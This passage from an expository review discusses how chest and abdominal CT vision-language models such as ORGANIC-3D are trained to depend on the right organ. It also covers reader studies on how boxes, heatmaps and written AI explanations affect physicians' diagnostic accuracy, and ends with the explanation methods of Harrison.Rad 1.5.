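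The other two losses compare pairs of scores. The mirror loss flips a scan from left to right and requires the sentence with the sides swapped to score higher than the original sentence. ConVIRT, by contrast, flipped images without changing the words. The matched-pair loss requires the patient with a finding to score higher than the matched patient without it. Both losses equal −log σ(a − b), where *a* is the score that should be higher, *b* is the other score and σ turns their difference into a probability. The loss is 0.47 when *a* is higher by 0.5 and 0.97 when *b* is higher by 0.5.

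### Which changes made the difference

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned COLIPRI on the same public scans. On CT-RATE, ORGANIC-3D's AUROC was only slightly higher than the baseline's, but its organ-erasure effect was more than twice as large, and its left-right accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 52.7% for the baseline. The baseline lacks the organ queries and routing as well as the four losses, so separating their effects requires comparing the intermediate versions.

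| Version | AUROC, CT-RATE | Erasure effect, CT-RATE | Erasure effect, Merlin | Left-right, CT-RATE | Left-right, Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLIPRI, fine-tuned | 0.864 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| With organ queries | 0.871 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 68.7% | 66.2% |
| With routing as well | 0.875 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 74.9% | 63.8% |
| With the four losses (ORGANIC-3D) | 0.877 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 76.9% | 63.8% |

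Most of the left-right improvement came from the queries and routing. The four losses added 2 points on CT-RATE and nothing on Merlin. Merlin's sentences also cover bones and the adnexa (the ovaries and fallopian tubes), which apparently have no separate left and right groups. This may be why routing didn't help there.

The losses account for most of the increase in organ dependence, without reducing accuracy. If erasing an organ removed all useful information, the AUROC would fall to about 0.5, so the largest expected drop for ORGANIC-3D is about 38 points. Its actual drop of 28.5 points is roughly three quarters of that, compared with a third for the baseline. These proportions are approximate because the erasure test covers fewer findings. The four losses were added at once, so the table doesn't show which was responsible. The erasure loss is the obvious candidate because it trains the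 model on nearly the same task as the test.

The matched-pair results are less impressive because AUROC fell by 0.052 for both models between all patients and matched pairs, from 0.864 to 0.812 for the baseline and from 0.877 to 0.825 for ORGANIC-3D. Liu and colleagues conclude that ORGANIC-3D relies least on co-occurring findings, but its higher matched-pair score may just reflect its higher overall accuracy.

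### Making a language model respond as well

Liu and colleagues also built a generative model by connecting the frozen ORGANIC-3D encoder to Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. They measured the share of correctly stated findings that the model withdrew when they erased the relevant organ, minus the share it withdrew when they erased a control organ. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions and reports, the difference was only 31% to 47%. An encoder that depends on the right organ is evidently not enough to make the language model's answers depend on it too.

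They then added a dependence loss. Let *d* be the log-probability of the correct answer on the patient's own scan minus its log-probability on another scan. If the other scan is the matched patient's, or the patient's own with the relevant organ erased, the loss is max(0, 1 − d). If it is the patient's own with a control organ erased, the loss is 0.5 × |d|. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.90 on the intact scan and 0.80 with the relevant organ erased. Then *d* is 0.12 and the loss is 0.88. The loss would reach zero if the probability with the organ erased fell to about 0.33.

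The final model, trained with this loss and another that directs the language model's attention to the relevant organ's vectors, withdrew 96% to 99% of findings on three datasets. No other model exceeded 69%. NV-Reason-CT, the strongest competitor, had the same AUROC on CT-RATE (0.863) but withdrew only 67%.

On CT-RATE, each addition to the training increased the effect of erasing an organ on the probability of "yes". The effect was 9.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 15.5 with the attention loss, 21.4 with the dependence loss, and 28.1 when the model also learned to list the abnormal findings before writing a report. The dependence loss lowered the F1 for findings in free-text reports from 27.4 to 19.8, but listing the findings first raised it to 56.8.

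When a model withdraws a finding after an organ is erased, it outputs "no" instead, which is not necessarily correct. If the lungs are missing from the scan, "no effusion" is as unsupported as "effusion". A better answer would be that the scan is insufficient, as in MedVIGIL.

### Responding to disease or to the edit

ORGANIC-3D trained on scans with organs filled in, and the organ-erasure test fills them in the same way. The model could learn to recognise a lung filled with uniform fat, which no real patient has, and return the base rate for every lung finding without becoming more sensitive to lung disease. Erasing a control organ does not rule this out, because it changes a different part of the scan.

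Lesion replacement is a more independent check because the encoder did not train on this edit, and the lesion and control patch are in the same organ. On ReXGroundingCT, a set of 464 CT-RATE test scans with outlined lesions, ORGANIC-3D had a hit rate of 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned baseline. On AbdomenAtlas 3.0, which has 926 test scans for liver, pancreas and kidney tumours, the rates were 70.7% and 70.1%.

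These gains are small compared with the doubling of the organ-erasure effect. The main results have no confidence intervals, but even with 1,000 lesions, a rate near 70% would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 0.6-point difference is not evidence of improvement. The released version of COLIPRI also scored 70.1% on ReXGroundingCT before any fine-tuning, so part of ORGANIC-3D's lead there comes from a slight decline in the baseline.

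The hit rate may understate the improvement, because it counts only which edit lowered the score more. A case that was already a hit would still count once if the drop after removing the lesion doubled. ORGANIC-3D also responds to individual lung lobes. When a sentence named one lobe, erasing that lobe lowered the score most in 74.7% of cases, compared with 43.8% for the baseline and about 20% for guessing among five lobes. Liu and colleagues say the response persists when they fill an organ with the density of water or the organ's own median density. The response therefore extends beyond the two fills used in training, but the model may still be responding more to the missing organ than to the disease in it.

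Gurram (2026) measured this kind of shortcut directly in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*. The study trained MedScope-4B, a small generative model, on two-dimensional medical images in which software had erased lesions. A version trained without control edits was tested on images that had been edited away from the lesion, using software not used in training. It reported 43.2% of the intact lesions as absent, so it had partly learned to treat any edit as a sign that there was no lesion. Training with control edits that left the lesion intact reduced this to between 16% and 23%. ORGANIC-3D's control-organ term should help in the same way.

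An edit can also leave signs of disease behind. Two trainee physicians still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, mostly outside colonoscopy, so a model that keeps its answer after such an edit may be right. In colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the polyps were gone, nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still reported 45% of the erased polyps on average, while MedScope-4B reported 1%. Liu and colleagues describe no comparable check of their replaced lesions.

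Swapping whole images avoids artificial edits but gives a less specific training signal. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* introduced CORAL, a model trained with a reward for a correct answer and a bonus half that size if its answer changes when the image is swapped for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3% on 400 questions. But when the researchers shuffled the image's patches, CORAL kept the same answer 70% of the time, up from 52% before this training. Gurram added a similar objective to MedScope-4B's training and found no clear benefit, because the model could already tell the two images apart easily.

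Another approach is to train models on the locations of lesions. *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (Church, Maqbool and colleagues, 2026) used the measurement lines and arrows that radiologists had drawn on scans during routine work. Software matched a line to a report sentence with the same measurement, then expanded the mark into a three-dimensional outline. This produced 105,000 pairs of phrases and regions without radiologists having to draw anything new. The resulting model, LocusCT, found 72.5% of lesions in a cancer test set and 77.3% in an emergency test set, where earlier models found at most 21%. A lesion counted as found if its Dice score, a measure of overlap, reached only 0.1. LocusCT is given a phrase describing a finding that is present and has to locate it, so these results do not show whether a diagnosis would depend on that region.

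Training on erased lesions also does little to help a model detect a disease that is nearly missing from its training data. MedScope-4B, whose first stage of training included only four images with a pneumothorax, detected none of the 48 pneumothoraces in an outside collection. After Gurram added pneumothorax patients to every stage, the retrained model detected 53 of 100 pneumothoraces in new patients and wrongly reported the condition in 5 of 100 patients without it.

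## What explanations do to readers' decisions

In hospitals, AI systems usually give advice and a doctor makes the diagnosis. Radiologists found most of RadPRISM's heatmaps and CLEAR's phrases convincing, but those ratings don't show whether such explanations lead to better diagnoses. Reader studies test this by giving physicians AI advice with different explanations and checking their diagnoses.

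### Boxes and example images

In 2022, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays with the help of an AI assistant called ChestAId. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the 220 were still in training. Each physician read eight cases from MIMIC-CXR. For each case, they opened the X-ray, then received ChestAId's diagnosis and could accept, edit or reject it. The diagnosis was correct for six cases and wrong for two.

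Radiologists wrote the advice and prepared the explanations attributed to ChestAId, a fictional AI system. One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the X-ray being read.

| | Box | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
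| Physicians' accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice, correct | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice, wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians shown boxes were more accurate when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, only about a quarter of the diagnoses were right in either group, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt, so they may not have noticed its influence.

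Two of the eight patients had a pneumothorax. Readers' diagnoses of these patients were right 297 out of 313 times (95%) when the advice was pneumothorax, but only 26 out of 115 times (23%) when it was pneumonia.

Every physician got some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better than a bare diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues (2023) did make that comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that physicians from internal and emergency medicine read X-rays significantly better with AI annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly. This result applies to cases where the AI's advice was correct.

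### Why better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful

A box can make a diagnosis easier to accept whether or not the diagnosis is right. The ChestAId researchers looked for this effect using a measure they called simple trust, roughly the percentage of agreement with the advice divided by the seconds spent on it. A physician who agreed completely after 10 seconds would score 10. Scores were higher with boxes by about 1.4 when the advice was correct and 1.3 when it was wrong.

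This measure rises when physicians decide faster, even if they agree no more often. Physicians in both groups were about equally accurate when the advice was wrong, so much of the increase may come from speed. The evidence that boxes made physicians decide faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that boxes led more of them to accept wrong advice.

An explanation can raise doctors' average accuracy without helping them catch errors, or even while making errors slightly harder to catch. With six of eight pieces of advice correct, the rates in the table give an average accuracy of 75.5% for boxes and 70.5% for example images. If only half the advice were correct, boxes would still lead, by 58.2% to 55.7%. At these rates, example images would have the higher average only if more than three quarters of the advice were wrong. In practice, doctors would presumably stop trusting such a system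 long before its advice was wrong that often.

The experiment also shows that an explanation can help without being faithful. No model had produced ChestAId's diagnoses, so the boxes could not show what had driven a diagnosis. When the advice was correct, the boxes still led to better decisions than the example images did. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point with their imaginary system that highlighted random words. A reader study can measure how an explanation affects decisions, but finding out what drove a model requires changing its input, as occlusion tests do.

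### Mixed results for heatmaps

Later research has not settled whether explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of medicine generally, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. These counts do not estimate the average effect, because they give small and large studies equal weight and the explanations differed.

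*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that heatmaps can be worth having, citing one of the more encouraging results, an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024). Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This second finding is better evidence than the higher average accuracy because it shows that heatmaps also helped when the AI was wrong.

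Other studies found less benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews one with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also had heatmaps. When the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. The review also found that users generally rate heatmaps favourably, so their approval is not good evidence that heatmaps improve diagnosis.

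Some study designs make it impossible to isolate the effect of a heatmap. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive care doctors recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then immediately reviewed the same image with the AI's heatmap and could change their answer. Any improvement could come from the heatmap's location, from learning that the software had flagged something, or from viewing the image a second time.

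### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong answer?

Wrong advice can greatly reduce readers' accuracy even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with simulated AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

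Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps protect against this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer.

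When radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed the altered ratings in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they saw it after their first reading, they wrongly revised that reading 33.9% of the time without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced readers benefited most from the heatmaps.

These results are the strongest evidence here that heatmaps can help radiologists reject bad advice, but the errors were unusual because the researchers changed the ratings after the model had produced them. If the heatmaps still came from the original prediction, they may have conflicted with the false rating and revealed the error. When a model itself makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same computation as its wrong answer and may support it. The heatmap session also seems to have come last, so some of the improvement could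 reflect experience with the system. The study had only six readers, so the results may not apply widely.

A more realistic test would use a model with a consistent flaw. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This suggests that showing doctors an explanation isn't enough to expose a shortcut. The drop in accuracy does not show that the explanations themselves did harm, because it combines their effect with that of the advice.

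One reason may be that a heatmap's position is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-ray classifiers at three sites, using two architectures and three heatmap methods. They concluded that overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's box should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. They did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps, but a reader who uses a heatmap's position to decide when to trust the AI may be misled if position doesn't predict correctness.

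The absence of a mark can also mislead readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI prompted readers to look at particular regions. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they were less likely to look at these cancers and spent less time on them when they did. A smaller study of chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), also found that AI marks changed how long radiologists looked at lesions and how much of the lungs they covered. Boxes and heatmaps therefore affect how readers search an image as well as what they decide.

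### Explanations in words

Models trained on reports can produce explanations in the language radiologists use, which may make their mistakes more persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text explanations, heatmaps, both, and no explanation. Eighty-five doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, divided among the four conditions. Text explanations led to overreliance on the AI, but text combined with a heatmap was the most useful. Explanations did harm when their quality didn't match the quality of the AI's advice, for example when a correct diagnosis came with a largely incorrect explanation.

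In a study by Song and colleagues (2026), summarised in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with the help of OpenAI models. When the rationales were better written, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). The second ratio would raise a 30% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to 42%. Greater expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

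In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a chest wall tumour was synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. But the quality of the rationales varied with the cases, so it may not fully explain why readers accepted a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to justify well, and a reader might believe it even without the rationale.

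In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by randomly assigning the explanation format. Their 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases that combined text and images. The radiologists were most accurate with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning may give readers more chances to notice a mistake, but an explanation that is easy to check can still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

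*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students. A box combined with a report, which grounded report generators aim to provide, did best. Participants rated its understandability 4.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 2.73 for a heatmap. Half the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong. Even with a box and a report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

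Only about 12% of the participants specialised in radiology. Each explanation type came with just one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, so differences between types could reflect the difficulty of the cases. Some explanations were mock-ups. One sample report, given to explain a diagnosis of atelectasis, described a small right apical pneumothorax and did not mention atelectasis.

Written explanations can also save time. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) tested its own model with radiologists, who saved substantial time writing reports when they could see the AI's full reasoning. A bare list of findings saved little time because they still had to locate and describe each one. The full output included a structured report, so much of the saving may have come from having a draft to edit. The radiologists mostly agreed that the AI had not biased them towards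 incorrect conclusions, but the ChestAId experiment suggests that physicians are poor judges of such effects.

### The explanations in Harrison.Rad 1.5

Developers now present several kinds of explanation together, as in Harrison.Rad 1.5, a generative vision-language model that Harrison.ai released in July 2026. The model drafts reports and answers questions about X-rays and mammograms. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) call its explanation methods "exploratory". The model is available for research only and is not cleared for clinical use.

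The model's heatmaps depend on the question, so asking about a pneumothorax and then about rib fractures produces different maps of the same X-ray. A user can also select one word of an answer, such as "effusion" or "left", and get a map for that word. Other maps come from the model's attention. The developers offer several methods because each can fail in different ways, and they consider agreement between maps more trustworthy than any single map.

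Mall and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are not faithful explanations by themselves, but then use the hit rate, how often the attention map falls in the marked region, as a "fidelity score". On MS-CXR, the hit rate was 90.2% but only 61.2% of the answers were correct, so at least 29% of cases combined a hit with a wrong answer. They take this as evidence that the model attends to the right region even when its answer is wrong. But the question may reveal the region, just as the phrase alone let the image generator place many findings. An occlusion test would be a better check.

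The difficult cases for a radiologist are those where the map is well placed but the model's answer is wrong. The map might draw the radiologist's attention to a finding the model got wrong, or it might suggest that the model analyzed the area properly. Hit rates cannot predict which effect would be more common.

The developers also tested whether the model uses internal directions that correspond to findings. For all 17 chest findings tested, subtracting the finding's direction lowered the score for the first part of the finding's name. Adding the direction raised that score at both tested strengths for only eight findings. For pleural effusion, the score fell by 2.0 when they subtracted the direction and by 3.2 when they added it at the same strength. Mall and colleagues still consider such directions dependable for detecting and suppressing findings. However, the scores might fall because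 any strong change to the model's internal signals lowers them. Adding random directions of the same size would test this.

The model's confidence score combines how widely its attention is spread, how much its attention heads disagree, and how unstable its internal signals are from layer to layer. It also corrects for tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. The developers say the score is not yet calibrated, so 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. In their examples, the corrected score was 0.79 for an answer about a lung mass and 0.76 for an answer about Wilhelm Röntgen's historic X-ray of a hand. The second answer was correct, and its lower score reflected an unusual image and question.
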